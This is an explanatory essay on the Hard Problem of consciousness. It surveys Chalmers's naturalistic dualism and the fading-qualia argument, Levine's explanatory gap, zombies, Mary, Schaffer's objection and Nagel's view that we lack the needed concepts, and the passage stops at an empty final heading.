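# The Hard Problem of consciousness: missing concepts or limits on what we can investigate?

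## What the Hard Problem is and two diagnoses of it

The Hard Problem of consciousness is the problem of explaining why and how experience accompanies physical processes in the brain. "Experience" here, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, means what it is like for a subject to be in a state, such as tasting chocolate or feeling pain. A rock can accelerate, but accelerating doesn't feel like anything to it, as Brian McLaughlin remarks in McLaughlin and Sobrado's *The Nature of Subjective Experience* (2026), a published conversation about the problem.

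The philosopher David Chalmers named the Hard Problem in 1995, but the puzzle is older. In 1866 the biologist T. H. Huxley found the appearance of consciousness from irritated nervous tissue as unaccountable as the appearance of the djinn when Aladdin rubs his lamp, and in 1974 Thomas Nagel's essay on bats made "what it is like" the standard phrase for experience. Chalmers separated the question about experience from several others that also go under the name of consciousness but that scientists know how to approach. People still disagree about what makes the remaining question difficult. Some think we lack a concept that would make the link between brain and experience intelligible. Others think the link is a set of regularities that could have been different, and that these are hard to find and test because nobody can measure another person's experience from outside.

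### Easy problems and the Hard Problem

Chalmers gave the name "easy problems" to the questions that scientists know how to approach. They concern functions, meaning causal roles in producing behaviour, such as telling stimuli apart, directing attention and staying awake. Scientists explain a function by finding the mechanism that performs it.

Reportability is a person's capacity to say what is going on in her own mind. If neuroscientists traced the whole mechanism that retrieves information about her internal states and passes it to the systems that control speech, they would have explained reportability, because reportability is just the ability to produce such reports. Someone who objected that the neuroscientists had explained how she produces the reports but not her reportability would be confused about the word. Chalmers calls such problems "easy" only in a relative sense, and he expected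 the details to take a century or two.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* presents this kind of explanation as a short deduction about genes. The first premise, which comes from analyzing the concept, is that the gene is the unit of hereditary transmission. The second is biologists' discovery that regions of DNA are the units of hereditary transmission. It follows that genes are regions of DNA, and nobody has to explain further why those regions are also genes. The deduction depends on the first premise, which defines the gene entirely by what it does.

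Chalmers claims that experience has no such description. Even if scientists had explained how someone detects chocolate in her mouth, recognises it, attends to it and talks about it, he thinks one could still coherently ask why all this comes with a taste. Daniel Dennett and others hold instead that, on reflection, the functions are all there is to explain. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers (2002) concedes that the dispute usually comes down to an intuition, though he thinks most people share it.

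### The explanatory gap

Joseph Levine introduced the term "explanatory gap" twelve years before Chalmers coined his label. It refers to the apparent failure of any physical account to make intelligible why experience occurs. In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) compares the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres. (C-fibres are a type of nerve fibre that philosophers use as a stand-in for whatever the right neural state turns out to be.) Before anyone knew what heat was, people thought of it as whatever expands the mercury in thermometers, makes some gases rise and so on. Physics and chemistry make intelligible how moving molecules could do these things, which leaves nothing about heat unexplained except the feeling of warmth, itself an experience. Pain also has a causal role, since it warns of damage and prompts avoidance,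 and the firing of C-fibres may explain how. But our concept of pain also includes how it feels, and Levine finds nothing in C-fibre firing that fits this feeling better than it would fit some other. He argues similarly that if we swapped the neural accounts of seeing red and seeing green, each would seem to suit the other experience just as well.

Levine concluded only that the identity of pain with brain activity, even if true, would strike us as a brute fact. He did not infer that pain is something over and above brain activity. He also raised the obvious objection that physicists do not derive the value of the gravitational constant from any deeper law, yet hardly anyone finds falling bodies mysterious for that reason, so perhaps we should accept the feel of pain in the same way. Levine admitted that he could not answer this properly without a theory of what makes a phenomenon intelligible.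 His partial answer was that we expect brute facts among the fundamental magnitudes of physics, so it would be odd to find them at the level of minds, which appear only in highly organised physical systems. This is only a reasonable suspicion, and much of the disagreement between the two diagnoses is about whether to share it.

### Entailment, zombies and Mary

Do the physical truths settle the truths about experience? The answer depends on what "settle" means, and philosophers distinguish several kinds of guarantee.

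One truth entails another a priori if ideal reasoning could derive the second from the first without further observation. For example, the fact that Tom is a bachelor entails a priori that he is unmarried. The derivation can be much longer. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, argue that anyone who has the concept of water, and who knows enough about how clusters of H2O molecules are distributed, behave and appear, could work out that water is H2O. She would not need a definition of "water", just as people can tell on reflection that a belief which is true by luck is not knowledge, although philosophers have failed for decades to define knowledge.

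Something is metaphysically necessary if it holds in every possible world, meaning every complete way things could have been, even those with different laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) uses gold as an example. A substance without atomic number 79 would not be gold, however closely it resembled gold, so gold has that number in every world where it exists. Yet chemists had to discover this. The example, which comes from Saul Kripke's work, suggests that something can be metaphysically necessary even if reasoning alone could never reveal it.

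Natural necessity is weaker. A claim is naturally necessary if it is true in every world that shares our laws of nature. For example, it is naturally necessary that nothing travels faster than light. Many philosophers think the laws of nature could have been different.

Physicalism is the view that the physical facts metaphysically necessitate all the facts, including those about experience. A merely natural necessity would be too weak for physicalists, because a dualist, who takes experience to be non-physical, can agree that under our laws of nature a working human brain always comes with experience.

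Two thought experiments test whether the physical truths entail the truths about experience. One concerns zombies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* defines as exactly like us in every physical respect but without experience. Hardly anyone believes that zombies exist, and Chalmers thinks that the laws of nature probably rule them out. But if ideal reasoning could find no contradiction in the idea of a zombie, then zombies are conceivable, and the physical truths do not entail the truths about experience a priori. Chalmers goes on to infer that zombies are metaphysically possible and that physicalism is false. In Kripke's image, God would have had more work to do after making the physical universe. Many physicalists reject this inference. They compare zombies to gold with the wrong atomic number, which is impossible even though reasoning alone cannot rule it out. Dennett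 suspects that people who claim to conceive of a zombie have not imagined one thoroughly enough. He has a point that conceiving of something properly is demanding, since someone can understand circles perfectly well and still see nothing wrong with a rational value for pi.

The other test is Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment about Mary. In the version he defends in *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986), she has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned from books and black-and-white television everything physical there is to know about people, including the functional roles of their brain states. Then she goes out and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson argued that she learns what other people's experiences of red had been like all along, and that she could not have inferred this from what she knew in the room. If so, the physical truths do not entail that truth a priori. David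 Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that she gains an ability, such as being able to imagine red, but learns no new fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, most physicalists prefer to say that she comes to know an old fact in a new way. On this view, she has acquired a phenomenal concept, which we use to think of an experience by how it feels. Jackson later changed his mind, and in *Postscript on Qualia* he sees no reason to hold that Mary learns anything new about how things are.

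Both cases bear directly only on a priori entailment. Concluding that physicalism is false requires a further premise linking what we can derive or conceive to what is possible. The gold example is the standard reason for doubting that premise.

### The two diagnoses

On the missing-concepts view, the gap between brain and experience is real, at least for us and at present, and it persists because we lack a concept that would show why the two go together. Nagel compared our position with that of the earliest Greek philosophers, who could not have understood how matter could be energy. Colin McGinn thinks that the problem has a solution which human minds may be unable to grasp. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) bluntly states the thought behind such views, that the gap is "structural, not empirical" and that no transformation rule leads from a third-person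 description of neurons to a first-person experience. That would explain why more data of the same kind will not help, but it does not yet show that a new concept would.

Holders of the regularity view expect that a full, tested account of which physical conditions go with which experiences would leave nothing further to explain. They think the link consists of contingent regularities, some of them brute, and point out that physicists accept brute regularities too. On this view, the remaining work is a familiar kind of science, in which researchers measure the brain, measure experience as best they can, largely through people's reports, and look for mathematical relationships between the two. The work is difficult because no instrument directly registers an experience such as the taste of chocolate.

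One can do that work without accepting the regularity view. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI systems, separates the Hard Problem from a "mapping problem" of finding what kind of functional organisation goes with experience. A physicalist could collaborate on the mapping with a panpsychist, who thinks experience exists everywhere in nature in some simple form. They would disagree only about whether a finished map leaves something out. Chalmers also wants to find the regularities, in the form of basic psychophysical laws, which state what physical conditions go with what experiences and do not follow from anything deeper.

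People in this debate use the word "contingent" in two senses, one for laws and one for limits on inquiry, and this causes confusion. A contingent law holds in our world but could have been otherwise. If the law that ties a certain brain state to the taste of chocolate is contingent, then in some possible world the same state goes with a different taste, such as mint. A limit on inquiry is contingent if better methods could remove it, just as a faster plane could let people get from London to New York in under an hour.

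Whether the link between brain states and experience is contingent doesn't settle whether science can discover it. The laws connecting the two could be contingent and yet permanently beyond our investigation. Levine imagines an alien who behaves exactly as we do when in pain but whose nervous system is hydraulic, with "D-valves" that open where our C-fibres fire. He asks what evidence could decide whether our kind of pain is the firing of C-fibres, or either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of D-valves. A sharper brain scanner would not seem to help. Conversely, if pain is identical with some brain state, the link could not have been otherwise, yet we might not know which state it is simply because we lack data. McGinn describes a third kind of limit, which no method of ours would lift but which creatures with other minds might not face.

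People also disagree about what a successful theory would have to add. *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (2026) credits Chalmers with recasting the debate as one about which properties must exist. Nineteenth-century physicists could not explain electromagnetism mechanically, so James Clerk Maxwell and others accepted electromagnetic charge and forces as new basic features of the world. Chalmers proposes to accept experience on the same terms. But this would not necessarily make the connection between experience and the brain intelligible. Someone could accept experience as basic, know the law that ties it to neural activity, and still have no idea why that law holds and not another.

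A new concept can make a connection intelligible without any new basic properties. When physicists came to think of heat as molecular motion, they could understand why a heated gas expands without adding to the properties they already recognised. The missing-concepts view calls for a concept of this kind. The phenomenal concept that Mary acquires is not enough, because it lets her think of red by how it looks but doesn't help her understand why that look goes with particular activity in the visual cortex. The concept we lack may pick out an unrecognised property that underlies the structure and dynamics physicists describe, in which case a theory would need both the property and the concept.

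### The complete list

Suppose someone has a complete and correct list that pairs every brain state with its experience. One line pairs a certain state, N, with the taste of chocolate. The two diagnoses differ on what, if anything, she still does not understand.

The holder of the list must have tasted chocolate, or she will partly share Mary's problem, because the printed words "taste of chocolate" cannot tell her what it tastes like. Paul Churchland once objected that a dualist lecturing Mary over black-and-white television would leave her as ignorant of red as the physicists had, and Jackson replied that such lectures would not tell her everything about experience either. But having the experience is not enough. Martine Nida-Rümelin describes Marianna, who leaves a black-and-white room for a place with coloured furniture and abstract paintings but no view of the sky. Marianna now knows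 red, yellow, green and blue by sight, but she cannot tell which of them other people see when they look at the sky. A holder of the list who has tasted chocolate has both the experience and the kind of pairing that Marianna lacks.

She also knows that her list is correct, so we can set aside worries about how anyone could have checked it. We need this assumption to see whether the whole difficulty is finding and testing the regularities. If it is, she should have no difficulty left.

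McLaughlin describes nearly the same situation and thinks that the Hard Problem would survive it in a sharper form. He warns against asking why N "gives rise to" the taste of chocolate, which assumes that N produces the taste, and prefers to ask what, if anything, explains the correlation. One possible answer is that nothing does and the correlations are fundamental laws, which he finds enormously implausible. Others are that N causes the taste or constitutes it. McLaughlin's own answer is that N is the taste of chocolate, a single state that we think of in two ways with no a priori connection between them. He would defend this identity as the best explanation of the correlation. Chalmers objects that the identity of genes with DNA follows from the complete physical truth about the world, whereas this one would have to stand underived, as a basic law does. David Papineau replies that identities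 do not need explaining. Their disagreement therefore bears on whether identifying the paired items on the list would solve the Hard Problem or mostly rename it.

On the missing-concepts view, the person with the list still does not understand why N goes with the taste of chocolate rather than another taste or none. On the regularity view, she has nothing left to understand once she has worked out the general laws behind the entries. Philosophers who blame the concepts we already have would tell her that her remaining question comes from how she thinks about the taste, not from a gap in her knowledge.

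## Chalmers's answer: basic laws linking brain and experience

Chalmers accepts part of each diagnosis. Like people who think we lack a concept, he believes that no physical description of the brain in the current terms of physics and neuroscience lets us understand why state N goes with the taste of chocolate. But he doubts that a better concept would remove the gap. He thinks the gap exists because the link between the brain state and the experience is contingent, and nobody can work out a contingent link just by understanding the brain better. So he proposes the kind of theory that people who hold the regularity view have in mind, in which experience is a basic property and simple laws connect it to the physical.

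### From the failure of reduction to naturalistic dualism

Chalmers's *How Can We Construct a Science of Consciousness?* (2004) gives the shortest version of the argument. Third-person data are what others can observe about a person, namely her behaviour and brain processes. First-person data concern what her experiences are like. Chalmers claims that third-person data concern only structure and dynamics, meaning how physical things are arranged and how they change. Low-level structure and dynamics, such as neurons firing, can explain high-level structure and dynamics, such as how she picks out a red jersey in a crowd. But they explain nothing else, and explaining how she picks out the jersey does not explain why she experiences red. He concludes that third-person data cannot wholly explain first-person data.

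Chalmers makes the same complaint about particular theories. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that consciousness is based on a rhythm of 35 to 75 hertz in the cerebral cortex, which might bind together information such as an object's colour and shape. Chalmers grants that the rhythm might explain binding, but asks why binding should come with experience. He thinks the same question would arise about any other physical process, including the quantum processes that some favour.

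Dennett thinks the functions are all there is to explain, so he would object to the jersey example. Others expect neuroscience to go beyond structure and dynamics one day, in ways nobody can yet imagine. The argument does little to rule this out, because it rests on the assumption that third-person data will always be of the kind we have now. If that assumption is wrong, the gap may be due to a missing concept.

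Even a successful argument against reduction would leave experience unexplained. For a positive theory, Chalmers turns to physics. Physicists take mass and space-time as basic, rather than explaining them in terms of anything simpler, and find the laws that govern them. Chalmers suggests doing the same with experience, much as Maxwell did with electric charge. The new laws would hold alongside the laws of physics, which Chalmers takes to form a closed system, without interfering with them.

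Chalmers calls this view naturalistic dualism. It is dualist because he holds that experience is not among the properties physicists recognise and does not follow from them. It is naturalistic because he adds only another kind of basic property that obeys laws, not souls or spirits. These laws hold with natural necessity, so they rule out zombies in our world but not in every possible world.

In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers argues that someone who agrees with McLaughlin that N simply is the taste of chocolate would still have a theory with the same structure as his, though she may think she has avoided the need for such laws. She would collect the same data and look for the same simple principles behind them, but call those principles identities instead of laws. Chalmers adds that if she insists on the word "identity", he will eventually stop arguing.

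If naturalistic dualism is true and physical causes suffice for everything physical, then a person's experience of chocolate seems to play no part in making her say "chocolate". Chalmers finds this position, epiphenomenalism, inelegant but not refuted. He considers two alternatives. Experience might affect physical events, perhaps where quantum mechanics does not determine the outcome, or it might be the intrinsic nature of the matter whose behaviour physicists describe, as Russellian monists think. He leaves the choice open.

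### Three proposed principles

Chalmers proposes three psychophysical principles. He expects deeper laws to explain two of them, structural coherence and organizational invariance. The third, the double-aspect view of information, is his candidate for such a law.

Structural coherence relies on a functional notion that Chalmers calls awareness. A person is aware of information in this sense when it is directly available to guide her behaviour in many ways, including what she says. According to the principle, the structure of her experience matches the structure of her awareness. Colour experiences, for example, vary in hue, saturation and brightness, and the visual system likewise analyses light along three axes. If the principle is right, a scientist who knew how a bat processes echoes could infer which echoes seem alike to it, but not what it is like for the bat to hear any of them. If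 someone's experiences of red and green were swapped, all the similarities and differences between her colour experiences might stay the same, so we cannot tell from their structure which of the two she has when she looks at a tomato. Structural coherence is the least disputed of the three proposals, and psychologists had suggested versions of it since the nineteenth century.

Organizational invariance is more contentious. Under this principle, if a system has experiences, its functional isomorphs have experiences of exactly the same kind. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they are in corresponding states and share a functional organization in enough detail to fix everything they are disposed to do. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) describes a functional organization by the number of components, the possible states of each, and how each component's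 next state depends on the states of all the others and on outside inputs. The description doesn't specify what the components are made of. So if a silicon chip could do the job of each neuron, a silicon copy of the brain of someone tasting chocolate would have the same experience of taste.

Many people find this hard to accept. Ned Block pointed out that the population of China could in principle organise itself like a brain, and thought it bizarre that a mind should result. Chalmers answers that it seems just as bizarre that a hundred billion neurons should produce a mind, but they do. He claims only that experience and functional organisation go together under our laws of nature, not that they are identical, so he can accept invariance and still think that a zombie involves no contradiction.

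The double-aspect view draws on Claude Shannon's notion of information as a set of possible states that differ from one another. A physical system embodies such a set when the differences between its states have effects further down a causal chain. A thermostat is a very simple example, since a difference in temperature decides whether the heating comes on. Chalmers observes that the same set of differences, such as the three-dimensional space of colours, appears in both a person's visual processing and her experience. He suggests that at least some information has both a physical and an experiential aspect. If all information has both, even a thermostat has some very simple experience, a possibility he finds counterintuitive but does not dismiss.

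In his reply to critics, Chalmers writes that the double-aspect view is more likely wrong than right, and in 2004 he said that we have little idea what form the basic principles might take. So naturalistic dualism is at present a view about what kind of laws to look for, and nobody has yet found such a law.

### The fading-qualia argument

To defend invariance, Chalmers supposes that it is false and that a functional isomorph of him, called Robot, has silicon chips instead of neurons and no qualia, the felt qualities of experience. He imagines himself at a basketball game, where the players wear bright red and yellow, the fans are shouting and he has a throbbing headache. Surgeons then replace one of his neurons with a chip that takes in the same electrical and chemical signals and sends out the same ones. They replace neighbouring neurons one by one until only chips are left and the patient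 is in effect Robot. At every step, his organization stays the same, and so does everything he is disposed to say and do.

At some point in the series, his experience has disappeared. It may have disappeared all at once, in which case replacing a single neuron ended his whole vivid experience and putting the neuron back would restore it. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely. In every basic law discovered so far, one quantity depends continuously on another, and it would be arbitrary for experience to vanish when exactly half the neurons, or a quarter of them, remained.

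The alternative is that the experience faded. Then a patient somewhere in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees a tepid pink where Chalmers saw bright red, hears a distant rumble instead of a roar, and feels only the mildest twinge in his head. Joe still exclaims at the bright uniforms and may well complain about the noise. He is sincere, because the processes that lead him to judge that the red is bright are the same as they were in Chalmers. So Joe is conscious, rational and attentive, but he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing and has no way to find out. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that Joe's experience has not faded. If it never fades, Robot is conscious too, contrary to what we supposed.

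The argument depends mainly on the premise that a conscious being whose reasoning is unimpaired will judge its own experiences roughly correctly. Chalmers presents this as a generalisation from known cases. When people drift off to sleep, their experience fades, but so do their powers of discrimination and judgment, and they do not go on thinking they are wide awake. Some blind people do insist that they can see, but Chalmers sets these cases aside because something has gone wrong with how they form beliefs, whereas Joe's belief-forming mechanisms work as well as Chalmers's own.

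Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports an objection from Block to this last step. On a natural view, something has gone badly wrong with Joe too, since his introspection gives him false answers about his experience. His introspective processes count as healthy only if health is a matter of functional organization, and an argument about how much functional organization determines can hardly assume that. There is also reason to doubt that the generalization applies to Joe. It is based only on people whose brains are made of neurons, and we can check their judgments about their experiences only against other things they say and do. It is decent evidence about ordinary people but not about someone whose brain is half silicon.

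In John Searle's version, the patient realises as the chips go in that he is going blind. He wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. His beliefs are correct even though his behaviour is misleading. Chalmers replies that no part of the system could hold these new beliefs, since the remaining neurons work as they did before and nobody supposes that the chips produce the patient's horror. This reply is good if beliefs depend on processing alone. But Chalmers has also said that he is growing more sympathetic to the idea that genuine belief requires experience. If it does, a change in Joe's experience might change his beliefs even though his processing stays the same.

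Mogensen's own response avoids saying that Joe is mistaken. Suppose that a vivid experience of the game just is a certain pattern of activity across the whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that its admirers gradually replace with gold. At some stage it is indeterminate whether the pedestal holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze of anyone else. Likewise, it may be indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but definite that he has no other. He never sees a tepid pink, so nobody who is definitely conscious is wrong about his own experience.

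This response depends on two assumptions. The first is that there can be borderline cases of experience, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to make sense of. The second is that the parts of an experience depend on the whole. Otherwise surgeons could replace only the neurons that handle vision, and Joe would hear the crowd as before while seeing nothing and insisting that he saw everything. Neither assumption is absurd, and anyone who thinks consciousness needs a biological brain has some reason to accept both. The fading-qualia argument therefore makes invariance harder to deny but doesn't prove it, which is about as much as Chalmers claims, since he says he has no conclusive proof.

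The fading-qualia argument also leaves part of the principle undefended. Even if Robot must have some experience, he might see blue where Chalmers sees red. To rule this out, Chalmers imagines a switch in his head that passes control back and forth between a small neural circuit and a silicon duplicate. If the two circuits came with different colour experiences, flipping the switch would change his experience of the apple on his desk from red to blue and back without his noticing, which he considers absurd. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find it absurd that introspection would miss such a change, and Dietrich and two co-authors (1998) argue that the argument has a gap that cannot be closed. The claim that isomorphs have the same experiences, and not merely some experiences, depends on this "dancing-qualia" argument. Chalmers once thought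 it stronger than the fading-qualia argument, but according to Mogensen he now considers it weaker.

### Joining first-person to third-person data

Thought experiments can at most narrow down what the laws might be. To go further, Chalmers proposed a research programme in 2004 that begins with ordinary experiments and, if it succeeds, ends with basic laws. Some researchers use only third-person data, for example to find out how the brain combines information about a single object. Others compare what people can do with and without experience. There is evidence, for instance, that people can take in the meaning of a single word without consciously seeing it, but not the meaning of a complex phrase. Still others describe the contents of experience in detail, including unusual ones like the colours that some people with synaesthesia see when they look at printed numbers.

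Chalmers sees the search for neural correlates of consciousness as the core of current research. One of his examples is Nikos Logothetis's work with monkeys. When a person is shown a different picture in each eye, they usually see the pictures alternately, even though the pictures do not change. Logothetis trained monkeys to signal which picture they were seeing and recorded the activity of their neurons as they did so. Firing in the primary visual cortex mostly matched the pictures shown, while firing in the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area, matched what the monkeys signalled. The inferior temporal cortex is therefore the better candidate for a correlate of visual experience, provided that monkeys have such experience and that their signals reflect it.

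A correlate of this kind is only one entry on the complete list. The next stage is to find principles that cover many entries, for example by relating the content of any visual experience to the activity of a certain group of neurons. Chalmers hopes to infer from these principles a few laws that hold for every kind of experience and every conscious creature. Scientists can pursue most of this programme without accepting his dualism, since they can treat the principles simply as correlations.

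Chalmers concedes that the programme would not explain why experience exists in the first place, just as physics does not explain why matter exists. This strains his agreement with the regularity view, because something would remain unexplained, though he thinks this is no worse than what remains unexplained in any other basic science. He also concedes that data are scarce, because experimenters cannot observe experience directly, and that no experiment could conclusively settle a disagreement between two people about what a third is experiencing. Where the data run out, he would choose between theories by their simplicity, their coherence and their fit with what each of us knows from our own case, though he allows that this may not always leave a single theory.

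To write down a law connecting brain activity with experience, researchers also need a precise notation for the experience. They can specify a colour by its hue, saturation and brightness, but nobody has anything comparable for a piece of music or a mood. In *First-Person Methods in the Science of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1999) wrote that the greatest challenge facing the field is to develop better methods for studying experience and better formalisms for describing it. Without these, researchers might find many correlations but be unable to state the law behind them.

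### Schaffer's problem of the physical correlate

Levine suspected that brute facts do not belong at the level of minds. In *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, Schaffer (2020) takes a related suspicion, which goes back to J. J. C. Smart in 1959, and develops it into an argument against Chalmers's laws. A basic psychophysical law would link a physical condition to an experience, and Schaffer asks what the physical condition could be. He does not object to experience appearing in the law, since that would beg the question against the dualist.

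The condition that a basic law links to experience must be simple enough for such a law, and it must accompany human experiences, because we want to explain those experiences' correlations with the brain. The law that anything whose C-fibres are firing is in pain might fit the human case, but the firing of C-fibres is a complicated biological process, and physicists do not expect such processes to appear in basic laws. Schaffer compares this with John von Neumann's version of quantum mechanics, in which a system's wave function collapses when someone measures it. Critics have complained that measurement has no place in a basic law, and Schaffer thinks that pain-related brain activity would be no better.

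A dualist could try to replace "C-fibre firing" with a list of every arrangement of particles that amounts to it, but the list would be immensely long and the arrangements would have little in common physically. She could instead propose that anything with one unit of negative charge is in pain. That is simple enough for a basic law, but it concerns electrons and doesn't explain why a person is in pain when she burns her hand. Schaffer concludes that no condition meets both demands, because human beings are neither simple particles nor the universe as a whole, and physicists have no basic properties for things of intermediate size.

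William Seager had raised an earlier version of this objection, that a basic law about complex functional organization would be as odd as a basic law about telephones. Chalmers agreed, but replied that invariance is not meant to be basic and that simpler laws, perhaps about information, might underlie it. Schaffer doubts that this helps. Even if the physical world ultimately consists of bits of information, a single bit is as remote from human pain as an electron is. He also considers integrated information theory, Giulio Tononi's proposal that experience depends on how a system integrates information. The quantities in that theory describe intricate patterns that very different physical systems could share, so they seem no better suited to a basic law than C-fibre firing.

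The dualist has other replies. She can deny that basic laws must be about simple things. This is coherent, but her laws would be unlike any others in science, and Chalmers's view appealed partly because its laws would resemble those of physics. She can propose a separate law for each arrangement of particles, but she would then need an astronomical number of laws and would have no account of how the arrangements are related. Or she can hold that particles have very simple experiences, which combine to form ours, but then she needs principles of combination. If these are further basic laws, they too must link simple things to something as complicated as a human mind, and Schaffer's question arises again. If they are stronger than laws, such as identities, a physicalist will ask why an identity can't link the brain to experience directly.

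Schaffer argues that each of these replies requires speculation that naturalistic dualism seemed to avoid, but he does not claim that they all fail. The strength of his argument depends on how far we trust the record of physics as a guide to laws about experience. A dualist who already thinks experience is unlike everything else in nature may not be much troubled if its laws are unlike other laws. The argument is a bigger problem for Chalmers, because he himself says it would be odd for a basic law to mention complex organization, and he expects the real laws to be simple.

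Schaffer prefers to think that facts about neurons ground facts about experience, roughly as facts about chemistry ground the fact that something is alive. Grounding can hold between complicated things, so his view avoids the problem of the physical correlate. But Schaffer admits that it shares another difficulty with dualism. Both views lead us to expect the correlations between brain and experience to have a compact description, which they may not have. Robert Adams doubted that all experiences belong on a common scale, on which the taste of anise might come between blue and the smell of hydrogen sulphide.

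## The view that we lack the concepts to understand the link

Chalmers accepts that state N could have occurred without the taste of chocolate, as it seems, so he needs laws to connect the two. Thomas Nagel thinks this apparent separability is an illusion, and that N and the taste seem able to exist apart only because our concepts of mind and brain do not show what connects them. Colin McGinn agrees that something intelligible connects brain and experience, but argues that human beings can never form a concept of it. Daniel Stoljar makes the more modest claim that we are ignorant of some kind of truth relevant to experience, and thinks this ignorance is enough to make our judgments about zombies unreliable.

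### Nagel on how physicalism could be true

Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, argued that we cannot yet understand physicalism because we have no conception of how it might be true. He did not argue that it is false. When we hear that one thing is another, we usually have a rough idea of how the two terms could refer to the same thing. Someone who learns that the morning star is the evening star, for example, can picture one planet that people see at different times of day. Nobody can picture anything like this for pain and a brain state, so "pain is a brain state" is harder to understand than the familiar word "is" makes it seem.

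Nagel thought the usual scientific examples do not help, for much the same reason Levine later gave when he compared heat with pain. A Martian without sight could still understand lightning as an electrical discharge, because how lightning looks to humans is not part of the phenomenon itself, but pain includes the way it feels.

Nagel allowed that we might have evidence for something we cannot understand. Suppose someone who has never heard of metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. If she knows nobody has opened the safe, she has reason to believe the butterfly was once the caterpillar, though she has no idea how. Nagel thought we may have the same kind of reason to believe that sensations are physical processes.

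### Blood, numbers and minds

In *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem*, Nagel (1998) explains what he thinks is wrong with our concepts. He compares three concepts, starting with blood. People had a concept of blood long before they knew that it contains cells and plasma. Their concept left room for that discovery because blood takes up space and can be examined under a microscope. The concept of a number, however, rules out some possibilities in advance. We know without any research that the number 379 has no parents, because a number cannot be a biological child.

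The concept of a mind falls somewhere between concepts that rule out physical discoveries and concepts that allow them. Descartes thought he could tell by reflection that a mind is not a material thing, roughly as we can tell that the number 379 has no parents. Nagel finds this much less evident, because mental events, unlike numbers, have at least a rough location, as well as physical causes and effects. But we cannot examine the taste of chocolate under a microscope, so the concept of a mind doesn't plainly leave room for physical discoveries either.

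Nagel's best example of a concept in this position is the concept of sound before anyone knew about sound waves. People could say roughly where a sound came from and how loud, high or long it was. If someone had told them that sounds have tiny physical parts, they would have understood this no better than a claim about how much a sound weighs. They might easily have concluded that their concept ruled out physical parts, when it only left open whether sounds have them. But they already knew enough about what causes and blocks sounds for scientists to look for something physical with the same causes and effects.

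The example shows that people can think a concept rules out an identity when it only leaves the question open. It doesn't show that we are making this mistake about experience, and Nagel himself points out a large difference between the two cases. The scientists who identified sound with waves didn't have to explain how a trumpet sounds to a listener, because they could treat that as a feature of hearing and not of the waves. We can't set the taste of chocolate aside in this way when we try to identify it with a brain state, because there is no further perceiver to whom we could attribute it.

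### Why the link might only seem contingent

If brain state N and the taste of chocolate cannot exist apart, we need to explain why we can so easily imagine one without the other. Nagel suggested an explanation in a 1974 footnote. We imagine a brain state perceptually, by putting ourselves in a state like the one we would be in if we saw it. We imagine a taste sympathetically, by putting ourselves in a state that resembles the taste itself. Since these are separate acts, we can always imagine the taste with a brain that lacks N, or a brain in state N without the taste.

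Nagel (2002), in *The Psychophysical Nexus*, adds that if the link is necessary, a person can't sympathetically imagine a taste without her own brain entering a corresponding state. She won't notice this, because her concept of the taste contains no information about her brain. She will therefore seem to succeed in separating the taste from the brain state whether or not they are separable, so her apparent success isn't evidence either way. This removes an argument for contingency, but Nagel accepts that it does not show the link to be necessary.

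In *Nagel's Explanation of the Illusion of Contingency*, Pereira (2024) describes Gordon Barnes's objection to a similar account by Christopher Hill. Barnes argues that if we may dismiss what we conceive about sensations whenever we can explain why we conceive it without supposing that it is possible, we may have to dismiss everything we conceive about them. We would then know hardly anything about what is possible for minds. Hill replies that he discredits only a narrow class of intuitions, those that people tend to get wrong when they lack the relevant science. Pereira sides with Hill and Nagel because having two ways of thinking about a state does not mean that there are two states. That is true, but a dualist can agree and still believe that there are two states in this case.

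Nagel's positive reason for thinking the link is necessary is that the mind depends so closely on the brain. Before modern chemistry, people knew that a fire in a small airtight space soon goes out, but nothing in the ordinary concepts of fire and air explained why. Once chemists understood fire as rapid oxidation, they could explain that it uses up the oxygen it needs and so could not have kept burning. Nagel thinks the strictness of the correlation should have made people suspect it was no accident even before they could explain it. He thinks the same is true of brain and experience, and says that unexplained dependence is never a solution but a sign that we don't know something fundamental.

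Chalmers's basic laws would produce the same dependence, however, so the observations do not favour Nagel over Chalmers. If anything favours Nagel, it is the record of strict correlations that later turned out to have a deeper explanation. The weight of that record depends on whether explanation must end in contingent laws somewhere. Nagel doubts that it must. He agrees with Sydney Shoemaker that how a thing acts on other things can follow from what it is, so a particle that did not affect others as protons do would not be a proton. Someone who thinks the basic laws of physics are contingent will be less troubled by contingent laws about experience.

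Nagel also holds that the necessity runs in both directions. He considers it "pretty certainly impossible" for a being with electronic circuits instead of a brain to have an inner life just like ours, so he must reject the invariance principle that Chalmers defends with his silicon Robot. This half of the claim has less support, because evidence that a person's experience changes only when her brain changes does not show whether a very different system could have the same experience.

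### What the new concept would have to do

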